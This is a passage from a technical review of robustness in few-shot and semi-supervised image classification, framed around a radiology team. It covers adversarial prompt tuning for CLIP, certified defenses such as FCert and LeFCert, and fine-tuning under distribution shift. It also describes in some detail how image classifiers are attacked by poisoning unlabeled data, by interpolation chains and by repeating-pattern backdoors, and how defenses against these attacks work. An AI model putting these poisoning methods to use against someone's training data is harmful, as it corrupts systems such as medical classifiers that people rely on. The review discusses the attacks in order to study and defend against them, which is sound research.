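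In 5-shot tests on mini-ImageNet, adversarial querying raised robust accuracy from 0% to 31.5% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. This is real progress, but the result is still weak, because a model that gave the same answer for every image would score 20% in a five-class task under any attack. A stronger test such as AutoAttack might also reduce the 31.5%. The method protects only against altered queries, so an attacker who can tamper with the support set can still mislead the model before it sees any query.

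Newer work starts from pretrained models such as CLIP, which can classify images without labeled examples. CLIP turns an image $x$ into features $z(x)$ and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into features $t_c$, and predicts the class $c$ whose $t_c$ best matches $z(x)$. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few lists of numbers learned from labeled images, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Adversarial prompt tuning learns these numbers from attacked images. This takes much less compute than adversarial training of the whole model, and the tuned prompt also works with names of classes that weren't used in tuning.

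A model's robustness doesn't reliably carry over to classes it wasn't trained on. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tuned a prompt for CLIP on some of the classes in Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, with attacks of up to $\epsilon = 4/255$. During training, the loss on attacked images stayed stable for the training classes but rose steadily for new ones. The gap between attacked and unaltered images also widened, but only for the new classes. A team that monitored robustness only on its labeled classes would miss this. Training on the worst support sets, as Agarwal and colleagues did, had the same limitation.

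The paper attributes the problem to spurious features, and illustrates it with two classes described by two numbers. The first number reflects what the object is, and the second is a shortcut. In training, the classes are centered at $(1.5, 3)$ and $(-1.5, -3)$. They are twice as far apart on the shortcut, so relying on it protects best against small alterations, and adversarial training favors it. For the new classes, the shortcut is reversed, with centers at $(1.5, -3)$ and $(-1.5, 3)$. The tuned prompt then gets every attacked example wrong, while a prompt that used only the first number would still work.

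Chen, Zhuang and colleagues propose a remedy called ADAPT, which trains several "decoy" prompts alongside the main one. The decoys learn to classify attacked images of the training classes while staying as different as possible from an ordinary handwritten prompt, so they should pick up shortcuts. The main prompt learns the same task, with a penalty for pointing in the same direction as a decoy:

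$$\cos^2(\bar t_{\text{main}}, \bar t_{\text{decoy}})$$

where each $\bar t$ is a prompt's text features averaged over the classes. The team discards the decoys after training. In tests on 15 datasets, ADAPT made the main prompt substantially more robust on new classes. It relies on the assumption that a feature far from the handwritten prompt is a shortcut. For the radiologists this could be wrong, because the sign that distinguishes a rare tumor may be one that CLIP's captions never described.

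## What can an attacker do by planting training examples?

An attacker who can't alter the scans that a trained model classifies may still be able to poison the data it learns from. A team using semi-supervised learning can't prevent this by reviewing its unlabeled data, because having a specialist check each of the radiologists' 100,000 routine scans would take about as much work as having the specialist label them. A team using few-shot learning can inspect every example, but with five support images per class, one bad image makes up a fifth of the evidence about that class.

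### Spreading a wrong label through unlabeled images

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) shows that an attacker who can add only unlabeled images can still lead the model to assign them wrong labels. For example, to make the model classify a particular photograph of a dog as a bird, the attacker takes a bird photograph from the victim's labeled set and adds a series of unlabeled images that change gradually from that bird into the dog.

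Early in training, the model learns the labeled bird. The next image in the chain looks almost the same, so the model gives it the pseudo-label "bird" and trains on it. This makes the model more confident that the following image is a bird, and the process repeats until it labels the dog "bird" too. Self-training adapted similarly to the gradually rotated digits, but there the labels it carried into the new domain were correct.

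Carlini tested this on FixMatch with 40 labeled CIFAR-10 images. The attack succeeded in seven of eight attempts with about 50 poisoned images among 50,000 unlabeled ones, or 0.1%. Across three methods and three datasets, it succeeded 67% of the time at 0.1% and 91% of the time at 0.5%. An earlier attack on fully labeled data needed to poison 1% of the data. For the radiologists, 0.1% would be 100 scans. The poisoned models stayed as accurate as before on other images, so a team that checked only test accuracy would not notice the attack.

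With only eight attempts per setting, seven successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. In a larger test, Carlini trained 1,600 models with half the unlabeled data and a quarter of the usual training. The attack succeeded 51% of the time, with rates ranging from 25% when the intended label was "horse" to 85% for labels such as "bird". Carlini couldn't explain why some images were much easier to attack than others.

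More accurate methods were easier to attack. With 250 labels and 0.2% of the unlabeled data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch and two other recent methods. It rarely worked against four older ones, including the Π-Model and Mean Teacher, which were only about 60% accurate. When Carlini made the recent methods less accurate by using a smaller network and less training, the attack worked less often against them too. This is probably because less accurate methods learn less from the unlabeled data, including the poisoned examples.

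Some changes raise accuracy without raising the risk from planted examples. When the number of CIFAR-10 labels rose from 40 to 4,000, attacks on a method called MixMatch went from succeeding five times in eight to one in eight. Attacks on another method, FixMatch, succeeded seven times in eight with either number of labels, so extra labels are not a dependable defense.

The basic attack requires the attacker to know one of the victim's labeled images. When the attacker didn't know one and poisoned 1% of the data, about half of the attempts produced the intended label. The rest still made the model misclassify the target, but with a different label. A person might also notice the blended images, which look like double exposures. Carlini therefore used an image generator to make the blends look more natural, and nine of ten attempts succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned.

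### Watching how predictions change during training

The simple blends are easy to find automatically. Each is a weighted average of the same two photographs, so any three lie on a straight line in pixel space, and a search for such lines took less than ten minutes. The search doesn't work for images from a generator, so Carlini also developed a defense that tracks only the model's predictions for the images.

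The prediction for an ordinary unlabeled image depends on many other images at once. The prediction for an image in the chain depends mostly on its neighbors in the chain, so it changes shortly after theirs do. Let $p_k(u)$ be the model's class probabilities for image $u$ after $k$ passes through the data, and let $\Delta_k(u) = p_{k+1}(u) - p_k(u)$ be the change during the next pass. Leaving out a term for the final predictions, the defense computes

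$$I(u,v) = \sum_k \big\|\Delta_k(u) - \Delta_{k+1}(v)\big\|_2^2$$

A small value means the predictions for $v$ repeat those for $u$ one pass later. For each image, the defense averages the values for its five closest matches and removes the image if the average is suspiciously low. In one run, ordinary images averaged about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002.

The defense caught every poisoned image, whether or not the attack had worked. It flagged no ordinary images when the attack had worked, and 0.1% of them, or about 50 in CIFAR-10, when it had failed. Removing those images did not significantly affect accuracy. The main drawback is that the team has to train twice, once to find the poisoned images and once without them. A single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took 20 hours on a graphics processor.

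The ordinary images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of each other, because their predictions also change together. A hospital archive with many almost identical slices from the same patient could therefore produce more false alarms than CIFAR-10 did. More seriously, Carlini tested the defense only on attacks that did not try to evade it. An attacker who knew about it could try to make the chain's predictions less alike, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat the defense.

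### Backdoors planted without labels

The chain attack changes the prediction for one chosen image, but a backdoor affects any image that contains the attacker's pattern. In the usual version, the attacker adds the pattern to some training images and gives them the same wrong label. An attacker who can't control the labels can instead add the pattern to images that already belong to the target class. If the pattern appears on 100 unlabeled images of birds, the model correctly gives them the pseudo-label "bird" and may also learn to associate the pattern with that label. If it does, it will classify a frog with the pattern as a bird. The pattern is a spurious feature like the scanner's bright border, but the attacker added it deliberately.

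Early backdoors of this kind did poorly, partly because semi-supervised methods distort their unlabeled images and blank out parts of them, which can destroy a small pattern. An attack succeeds on a test image from another class if adding the pattern makes the model assign the image to the attacker's class. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (Lee, Kao and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks without access to labels had reached success rates of at most 37.5%. In 2023, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr reached 97% by poisoning 0.2% of the data with a faint pattern that repeats across the whole image, so that blanking out one square leaves the rest of the pattern intact.

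Lee and colleagues developed UPure, a defense against such repeating patterns. An image can be written as a sum of waves, where long waves describe large shapes and short waves describe fine detail. A small repeating pattern consists mostly of short waves, so UPure adds random noise to the shortest waves in every unlabeled image before training. With FixMatch and 100 labeled CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the backdoor's success rate from 97.5% to 0% and accuracy on ordinary images from 92.8% to 91.1%. With another method, ReMixMatch, the backdoor still succeeded 30% of the time on CIFAR-10, and the defense lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by almost 11 points.

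Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, combined three measures in a defense called Backdoor Invalidator:

- It blurs every image slightly, which weakens fine patterns.
- Early in training, it teaches the model which classes an unlabeled image does *not* belong to. The idea is that a pattern can easily come to predict one class, but is harder to use for ruling out all the others.
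- Later, it blends unlabeled images with labeled ones from various classes, so that the pattern no longer appears only with the target class.

This defense lowered the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. The average evidently covers only the two strongest of the study's five attacks, since the other three never succeeded more than 36% of the time without a defense.

With FixMatch on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 65.4% under one of the two strong attacks, contrary to the statement in the paper's abstract that the method "does not sacrifice accuracy on clean data". The method also depends heavily on labels. The table gives its percentage accuracy on ordinary images under the same attack.

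| Labels per class | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.1 | 60.9 | 49.6 |
| 25 | 86.4 | 83.0 | 65.4 |
| 100 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 66.9 |
| 400 | 93.4 | 94.7 | 77.9 |

STL-10 is a set of larger photographs with 100,000 unlabeled images. Part of the drop would happen without any defense, because fewer labels make the task harder. But FixMatch on its own reached about 95% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, compared with 86.4% here. Wang, Geng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say it arises partly because the method relies on labeled data to learn the real features of each class.

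Comparisons between defenses also vary a lot from paper to paper. One obvious defense is to fine-tune the finished model on the labeled images, which the attacker hasn't touched. Lee and colleagues found that this cut the backdoor's success rate against FixMatch on CIFAR-10 to 3.6%, while Wang, Geng and colleagues found that the rate was still 86.5% afterward. The second team had to rebuild the attack from its published description, and the two teams probably fine-tuned differently. Anyone choosing a defense can't rely on either paper's ranking without testing the options on their own data.

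Neither paper tests its defense against an attacker who knows about it. UPure and the blurring step are both designed for patterns made of fine detail, so a coarser pattern might get through. The other two parts of Backdoor Invalidator don't depend on what the pattern looks like and might still work, but these experiments don't test that. More poison also weakened the defense. When the attacker put the pattern on every unlabeled image of one CIFAR-100 class, or 1% of the dataset, the backdoor succeeded 21% of the time.

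### Altered support sets

In few-shot learning, the attacker has far fewer images to work with, but each has more influence. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) studies attacks that slightly alter support images but leave their correct labels in place. Its main target is Simple CNAPs, a relative of prototypical networks that also adjusts its feature extractor to each support set.

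The attack computes how a small change to each support image would affect the adapted model's errors on a set of queries, and changes all the chosen images together to make those errors as large as possible. If $S$ is the support set, $\delta$ the changes and $\theta(S+\delta)$ the model after it adapts to the altered images, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L^{\text{query}}\big(\theta(S+\delta)\big)$$

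Planted training examples affect every prediction the model makes after adapting to them, while an attack on a query affects only one. Oldewage and colleagues therefore measured the planted examples' effect on queries that weren't used to create them.

When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack was very effective even though it altered only 20% of the images in each class. In some tests, the model did worse than random guessing. Ordinary adversarial examples, each designed on its own to fool an already adapted model, did much less damage when the team put them into the support set as a baseline.

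This advantage disappeared when the team made the altered images for one model and used them on another that differed only in its feature extractor. The coordinated images did no better than ordinary adversarial examples, even though the attacker had more freedom than before, altering half or all of the support set and making changes at least six times as large. When the attacker altered only half of the images, both kinds did much less harm to the second model than to the first.

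Oldewage and colleagues tried several ways to make the attack transfer better. Relabeling the support images with the second model's predictions helped, but it also helped ordinary adversarial examples. They also tried starting from those examples, varying the unaltered images, and randomly switching off parts of the first model while preparing the attack. None of the four changes made the coordinated images clearly more effective than ordinary adversarial examples. The attack seems to fit the details of one model too closely.

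That protects the radiologists only to a limited extent, because if they use a public pretrained model, the attacker can download the same feature extractor and doesn't need the attack to transfer. Carlini found something similar with unlabeled data. When the victim continued training from a model whose weights the attacker knew, eight of ten attempts succeeded with 0.1% of the new data poisoned.

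### Proving that a few bad examples can't matter

A defense that stops known attacks may fail against new ones. A certified defense avoids this problem because it comes with a proof that no change to a limited number of training examples can alter a given prediction. One older approach divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so three altered examples can affect at most three votes. But if there are only five images per class, splitting them among five classifiers would leave each with one image per class, and their votes would be unreliable.

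Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, developed a method that keeps all the images together. A pretrained model turns each image into features, and FCert measures the distance from the query to every support image. For each class, it sorts the $K$ distances from smallest to largest, $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_K$, discards the $K'$ smallest and the $K'$ largest, and averages the rest:

$$R = \frac{1}{K-2K'}\sum_{i=K'+1}^{K-K'} d_i$$

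The class with the smallest $R$ is the prediction. With five images per class and $K'=2$, only the middle distance remains.

Suppose a query's distances to five cancer scans are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its distances to five healthy scans are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The middle distances are 3 and 7, so FCert predicts cancer. If an attacker replaces the nearest cancer scan with one at distance 100, the middle distance for cancer rises only to 4, still below 7, and the prediction stays the same. If the method averaged all five distances instead, the replacement would raise the cancer average from 3 to 22.8, above the healthy average of 6.8, and the prediction would change.

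To certify the prediction, FCert computes the worst an attacker could do by altering $T$ scans in each class. In the predicted class, the attacker would move the $T$ nearest scans far away, which shifts the remaining window $T$ places up the sorted list. In the other class, the attacker would move the $T$ farthest scans very close, which shifts the window $T$ places down.

| | No attack | One altered scan per class | Two altered scans per class |
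|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible distance for cancer | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Smallest possible distance for healthy | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Prediction | Cancer | Cancer, guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

If an attacker alters one scan per class, the model still predicts cancer however those scans are changed, because 4 is less than 6. That prediction is no longer guaranteed if the attacker alters two per class, because 5 is more than 4.

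Wang, Zou and Jia prove that this certificate is tight, meaning that some attack can change the prediction or produce a tie by altering one more image per class. In the example, the attacker could replace the two nearest cancer scans with copies of the one at distance 5, and the two farthest healthy scans with copies of the one at distance 4. The middle distances would then be 5 for cancer and 4 for healthy, so FCert would predict "healthy". Even a better analysis of FCert therefore couldn't guarantee the original prediction against two altered scans per class, though a different classifier might withstand them.

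The number of shots limits how much FCert can guarantee. $K'$ can be at most $(K-1)/2$, rounded down, so one or two images per class allow no trimming and no certificate. With three images per class, FCert can tolerate at most one bad image per class, and with five it can tolerate two. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction won't change, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only queries that are both correct and certified.

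Without an attack, FCert was about as accurate as prototypical networks on three image datasets. Its guaranteed accuracy under attack was higher than the accuracy ordinary few-shot methods kept against one particular attack. Each five-class result comes from only 100 queries, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Adding the names of the classes

FCert uses only images, but models such as CLIP can also compare an image with the name of a class. An attacker who alters support images can't change that name. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use this in a method called LeFCert, published in October 2025. They add a second term to the trimmed distances, which gives the score

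$$R_c = \sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M} p_i + \lambda\,\bar q_c\, d(x, t_c)$$

Here the $p_i$ are the sorted distances from the query to the support images of class $c$, $M$ is the number discarded at each end, and $d(x,t_c)$ is the distance from the query to the class name. The constant $\lambda$ sets the overall weight of the text, and $\bar q_c$ is the average distance from the support images to the class name. An attacker can influence this average, so LeFCert trims it in the same way and includes it in the worst case. Lai and colleagues intend the text to count more when the support images match it, but in this formula a close match makes the text term smaller.

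LeFCert's use of text improved accuracy both with and without attacks. On CIFAR-FS with five classes and ten images per class, LeFCert classified 98% of queries correctly without an attack, compared with 88% for FCert. On a collection of ImageNet classes, its certified accuracy with three altered support images was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. These tests used ten episodes with one query per class, so with five classes each query accounts for two percentage points.

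The basic version therefore costs no accuracy compared with FCert. The cost appears in a variant that tries to withstand more altered images by assuming that the attacker changes each one only slightly. It averages the features of many copies of an image with random noise added. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker's change has length at most $r$, the averaged features can move by at most

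$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{r}{\sigma}$$

The features of a single copy have length 1, and with $r = 0.25$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the limit is about 0.4. Doubling the noise halves the limit but makes the images harder to recognize, which lowers accuracy even without an attack. Lai and colleagues recover some of the lost accuracy by using an image generator to remove noise before computing the features. With seven altered images, this variant had a certified accuracy of 48%, compared with 0% for the other methods. The comparison is uneven because the other methods' guarantees cover an attacker who can replace images entirely.

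Another variant analyzes queries together, because an attacker has to choose one poisoned support set for all of them. The usual certificate allows a different worst case for each query. On CIFAR-FS with four altered images, analyzing 100 queries together raised certified accuracy to 94%, compared with 37% for FCert. This guarantee covers how many of the 100 predictions will hold, but not which ones. A hospital could use it to estimate how many diagnoses an attack might change, but not to vouch for a particular patient's result.

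All these certificates assume that the pretrained model is sound. Wang, Zou and Jia do not consider attackers who tamper with its training data, or backdoor attackers who alter both the query and the support set. An attacker who poisoned the pretrained model could distort the distances, and trimming them would then provide no guarantee.

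## Do large pretrained models keep their robustness when adapted with few labels?

Further training can make a pretrained model less robust even if nobody has tampered with it. CLIP, which matches images with text, recognizes objects in sketches, cartoons and unusual photographs very well before it is adapted. The radiologists would have to adapt it with 100 labeled scans, and they need to know whether it would still be robust to distribution shift afterward.

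### Classifying images without labeled examples

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, which was trained on 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. At each training step, one network computes features for $N$ images and another does so for their $N$ texts. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. Each step uses $N = 32{,}768$ pairs, so the model has to pick out each image's text from among that many candidates.

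Because of this training, CLIP can classify a photograph by comparing it with one caption per class and choosing the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples. In effect, the captions supply the weights of the network's final layer, which would normally come from training on labels.

The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly in this way, about as many as a standard network trained on 1.28 million labeled ones. The wording of the captions matters, partly because a class name alone, such as "crane", can mean a bird or a machine. Using better captions and averaging over several of them raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points across 36 datasets.

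### Separating robustness from accuracy

A model may do well on sketches because it is more accurate overall. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models. One scores 80% on the original test and 75% on a shifted one, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

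They plotted both accuracies for 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the points lay close to a line once they had rescaled the axes. The line predicts the accuracy under shift of an ordinary model whose original accuracy is $x$:

$$\beta(x) = \sigma\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the logit, and $w$ and $b$ describe the line. *Effective robustness* is how far a model $f$ lies above it:

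$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)\big)$$

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, fitted such a line to the average accuracy on five ImageNet variants and got $w = 0.825$ and $b = -1.609$. A mid-sized CLIP model scored 67.9% on ImageNet without any labels. The line predicts 27.1% on the variants for an ordinary model of that accuracy, but CLIP scored 57.4%, so its effective robustness was about 30 points.

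That number is remarkable compared with earlier results. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, many of them designed to be robust, and found that most techniques gave no effective robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which typically added a point or two on new test sets and sometimes nothing. However, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP's advantage almost entirely on natural shifts, and CLIP generally did no better than standard models on the benchmark's other tests.

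A method can raise effective robustness just by lowering accuracy on the original data. Taori and colleagues therefore count a method as useful only if it also raises accuracy under shift.

### Why fine-tuning can lower accuracy under shift

In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) trained all layers of a large CLIP model on ImageNet's labeled photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on the five variants fell from 73.3% to 68.6%. The model improved on ImageNetV2, which closely copies the original test, and got worse on the other four.

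A team that measured only the first of these changes would think its model had improved. Wortsman and colleagues also found that two learning rates (the size of the training steps) could give ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart but accuracies under distribution shift as much as 8 points apart. Even plentiful labeled data from the original source may therefore not show which settings keep the model robust.

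Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain how fine-tuning can reduce robustness even when the pretraining is good and the labels are clean. Suppose the severity of a disease is $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ measure two signs in a scan. Pretraining has produced the ideal feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$ with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and a new final layer multiplies it by $v$. The second sign is absent from every training scan ($x_2 = 0$) but occurs at a new hospital.

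If the team freezes the feature and trains only $v$, then $v$ ends at 1 and the model is right everywhere. If the team instead trains everything at once, starting from $v = 0$, $b_2$ stays at 1 because the training scans contain no information about it, while $v$ and $b_1$ change together until $v b_1 = 1$. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays constant, which gives $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model then predicts $x_1 + 0.79\,x_2$, which fits every training scan perfectly but underestimates the second sign by 21%. Starting from $v = 2$ gives $x_1 + 1.82\,x_2$, which overestimates the second sign by 82%.

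Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features in the directions that the training data cover and leaves the others unchanged, so one final layer no longer suits both. They prove that this happens at every point in training in linear networks with good pretrained features, so stopping early doesn't avoid it.

Their remedy is to train the last layer first, with everything else frozen, and then train the whole network. In the example, $v$ is already 1 when the second stage begins, so nothing needs to change. The table shows average accuracy in percent over their datasets, which include ten shifts.

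| What the team trains | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Last layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Last layer, then all layers | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Training all layers beat training only the last layer on just two of the ten shifts, both close copies of the original test. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In a test on 17 kinds of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only 13% further than those of shifted images, though the two-stage method moved both less than a tenth as far as fine-tuning did.

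### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues propose a simpler remedy called WiSE-FT. They fine-tune the model as usual and then average each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

where $\theta_0$ are the zero-shot model's weights, $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. With the large CLIP model, this gave 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the variants, better than either model alone on both. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original.

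If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models is the same as averaging their scores. Suppose a sketch shows a lemon. The zero-shot model scores "lemon" 4 points above "tennis ball", and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon". The averaged model scores "lemon" 1.5 points above "tennis ball". Averaging helps because each model tends to be more confident on the data it handles better, as Wortsman and colleagues confirmed on most of their test sets.

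Averaging works even when all layers have changed, which is more surprising because averaging two networks trained from different random starts usually gives one that does no better than chance. The fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their weights, for reasons nobody has fully explained. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to language models, averaging the weights from an early and a late stage of fine-tuning to combine the early model's varied answers with the late model's accuracy.

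The best $\alpha$ depends on the number of labels. Wortsman and colleagues trained the last layer on 1 to 50 images per class from seven datasets and tested it on the same datasets. With one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the trained layer, and small values of $\alpha$ worked best. With more labels, larger values worked better.

### Do the remedies work with fewer labels?

Kumar and colleagues used training sets of at least 20,000 images, and most of the WiSE-FT results come from full datasets. Singh and colleagues tested several remedies with less data, using ImageNet with 1, 5 or about 13 images per class. They also used two WILDS datasets, whose test images are animal photographs from new cameras and tissue images from a new hospital. Their smallest training sets had at least 1,000 images, ten times as many as the radiologists have.

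On ImageNet, CLIP did best when it was changed very little. It scored 57.4% on the variants without any labels, but averaged 27.5% with a new final layer trained on the few labels. That layer started from scratch, so it didn't use what CLIP had learned about the class names.

On tissue images the opposite was true. With captions that described each image as a "normal" or "tumor" patch, CLIP scored 51.6% at the new hospital, where guessing would score 50%. Training a final layer raised this to 77.3%. DINO, a model pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, reached 84.3% with the same kind of layer, even though CLIP was pretrained on about 300 times as many images.

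The next table shows each remedy's accuracy, in percent, on new cameras and at the new hospital. MSN is another model pretrained without labels. A "model soup" averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. The CLIP figures are averages of two runs.

| Model and method | Animals, 1,370 labels | Animals, 129,809 labels | Tissue, 3,000 labels | Tissue, 15,000 labels | Tissue, 302,436 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
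| MSN, ordinary training | 14.2 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
| DINO, ordinary training | 13.8 | 43.0 | 86.4 | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| CLIP, last layer first | 19.9 | 33.9 | 80.8 | 76.8 | 87.7 |
| CLIP, model soup | 16.8 | 35.1 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 89.6 |
| CLIP, WiSE-FT | 22.9 | 44.9 | 88.9 | 86.8 | 94.4 |

Results with full data did not reliably predict results with less data. CLIP with its last layer trained first beat both MSN and DINO when all the tissue labels were available, but fell below both with 15,000 labels. On animal photographs, the same training method helped with few labels and hurt with many. Chance also had a large effect. With 3,000 tissue labels, two runs of this method scored about 74% and 87%.

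WiSE-FT has the highest score in every column, and Singh and colleagues report that it was the only remedy that significantly improved robustness across all three datasets. For tissue, this conclusion is misleading. They chose $\alpha$ by accuracy on images from the original hospitals, and the best value was 1, which means no averaging. The tissue score therefore comes from ordinary fine-tuning that started from the caption-based final layer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, average accuracy over the smaller tissue sets was 60.0% instead of 87.7%, as expected when averaging with a model that performs at chance. On animals, where zero-shot CLIP was weak but far above chance, WiSE-FT did average the two models, and this helped.

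Effective robustness is also hard to use on the tissue images. The line that predicts accuracy under shift fits ImageNet and the animal photographs well, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 and 0.96, but explains only half of the variation between models on tissue. A hospital could not reliably use the line to identify which model was unusually robust.

### Learned prompts and adapters

Other methods freeze CLIP's networks and train a small number of added parameters. CoOp uses ordinary prompt tuning, learning numbers that replace the caption's wording. CoCoOp makes those numbers depend on the image being classified, which is meant to improve generalization.

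Tip-Adapter needs no training at all. It stores the features of the labeled images and gives each class $c$ the score

$$\text{text score}_c + \lambda \sum_{i \in c} e^{-\beta\,(1 - s_i)}$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the query and labeled image $i$, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are constants. If $\beta = 5$, a labeled image with a similarity of 0.9 adds 0.61 to the sum and one with a similarity of 0.5 adds only 0.08, so the closest examples dominate. The caption still counts, which protects the prediction when none of the labeled images resembles the query.

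Wortsman and colleagues compared CoOp with their own method, WiSE-FT, using a mid-sized CLIP model and 16 labeled images per ImageNet class. With no labels and 80 carefully written captions per class, the same model scores 68.3% on ImageNet, 77.6% on paintings and cartoons (ImageNet-R) and 48.2% on sketches. CoOp scored higher than this on ImageNet's ordinary photographs (71.7%) but lower on ImageNet-R (75.3%) and sketches (47.9%). WiSE-FT scored higher on all three, with 72.4%, 78.5% and 49.7%.

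*Causal Disentanglement and Cross-Modal Alignment for Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar 16-shot comparison with a smaller CLIP model. The paper's own method, CCA, resembles Tip-Adapter but first separates CLIP's features into statistically independent components. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
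| New final layer | 56.1 | 45.6 | 19.1 |
| CoOp | 63.0 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| Tip-Adapter, no training | 61.8 | 54.4 | 35.7 |
| Tip-Adapter, tuned | 65.5 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| CCA, no training | 63.0 | 55.4 | 36.6 |
| CCA, tuned | 66.0 | 57.3 | 35.9 |

The new final layer did worst everywhere, and on ImageNet it scored below the 60.3% that this CLIP model gets with no labels. Tuning Tip-Adapter and CCA on the labeled photographs added 3 to 4 points on ImageNet and about 2 on its close copy, but lowered accuracy on sketches by 0.7 points. Full fine-tuning has the same trade-off, but this one is much smaller, probably because there is less to change. CCA's lead over Tip-Adapter is about a point or less in most comparisons, and CCA had some extra help because Jiang and colleagues computed its components from 100,000 ImageNet photographs.

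The methods also differ in how they handle unseen classes. A learned prompt can be combined with any new class name, but it may work well only for the classes used to learn it, as with the adversarial prompts described earlier. Tip-Adapter can't add labeled evidence for a new class until someone labels images of it.

### Is unlabeled data still worth using?

Most of the semi-supervised methods described earlier start from random weights, and a strong pretrained model may already provide what these methods extract from unlabeled images. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six datasets on which frozen pretrained models perform poorly. The datasets cover textures, scenes, satellite images, eye disease, counting objects and judging distances on the road, with 1 to 80 labels per class.

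They started from CLIP or from DINOv2, a newer relative of DINO, and changed only a small part of each model, using either LoRA, which learns small additions to the existing weights, or AdaptFormer, which inserts small extra modules. They had too few labels to spare any for choosing settings, so they scored each setting on unlabeled images, for example by how clearly the features formed clusters. The settings they chose averaged 2.6 points below the best possible accuracy, compared with 8.9 points for random settings.

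The table gives average accuracy in percent over 12 tests.

| Method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 55.7 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 53.7 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| FlexMatch | 56.2 | 53.9 | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| SoftMatch | 59.7 | 56.3 | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| FineSSL | 53.9 | 51.6 | 49.8 | 46.8 |
| Self-training, one model | 54.7 | 56.7 | 52.9 | 52.5 |
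| Self-training, four models vote | 60.5 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.5 |

The four established methods beat training on the labels alone in only 3 of 16 combinations, even though one of them, FineSSL, was designed for pretrained models. *Erasing the Bias* (2024), which introduced FineSSL, says that such models can favor some groups of classes because their pretraining data were uneven. When Zhang and colleagues started SoftMatch from a model already tuned on the labels, it made that model worse on all three datasets they tried.

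The averages hide large differences between tasks. On satellite images with one label per class, SoftMatch raised the accuracy of CLIP adapted with LoRA from 59.5% to 78.7%. On the distance task with five labels per class, it lowered accuracy from 60.1% to 42.9%. A team with only a handful of labels would have trouble telling whether SoftMatch would help or hurt on its own task.

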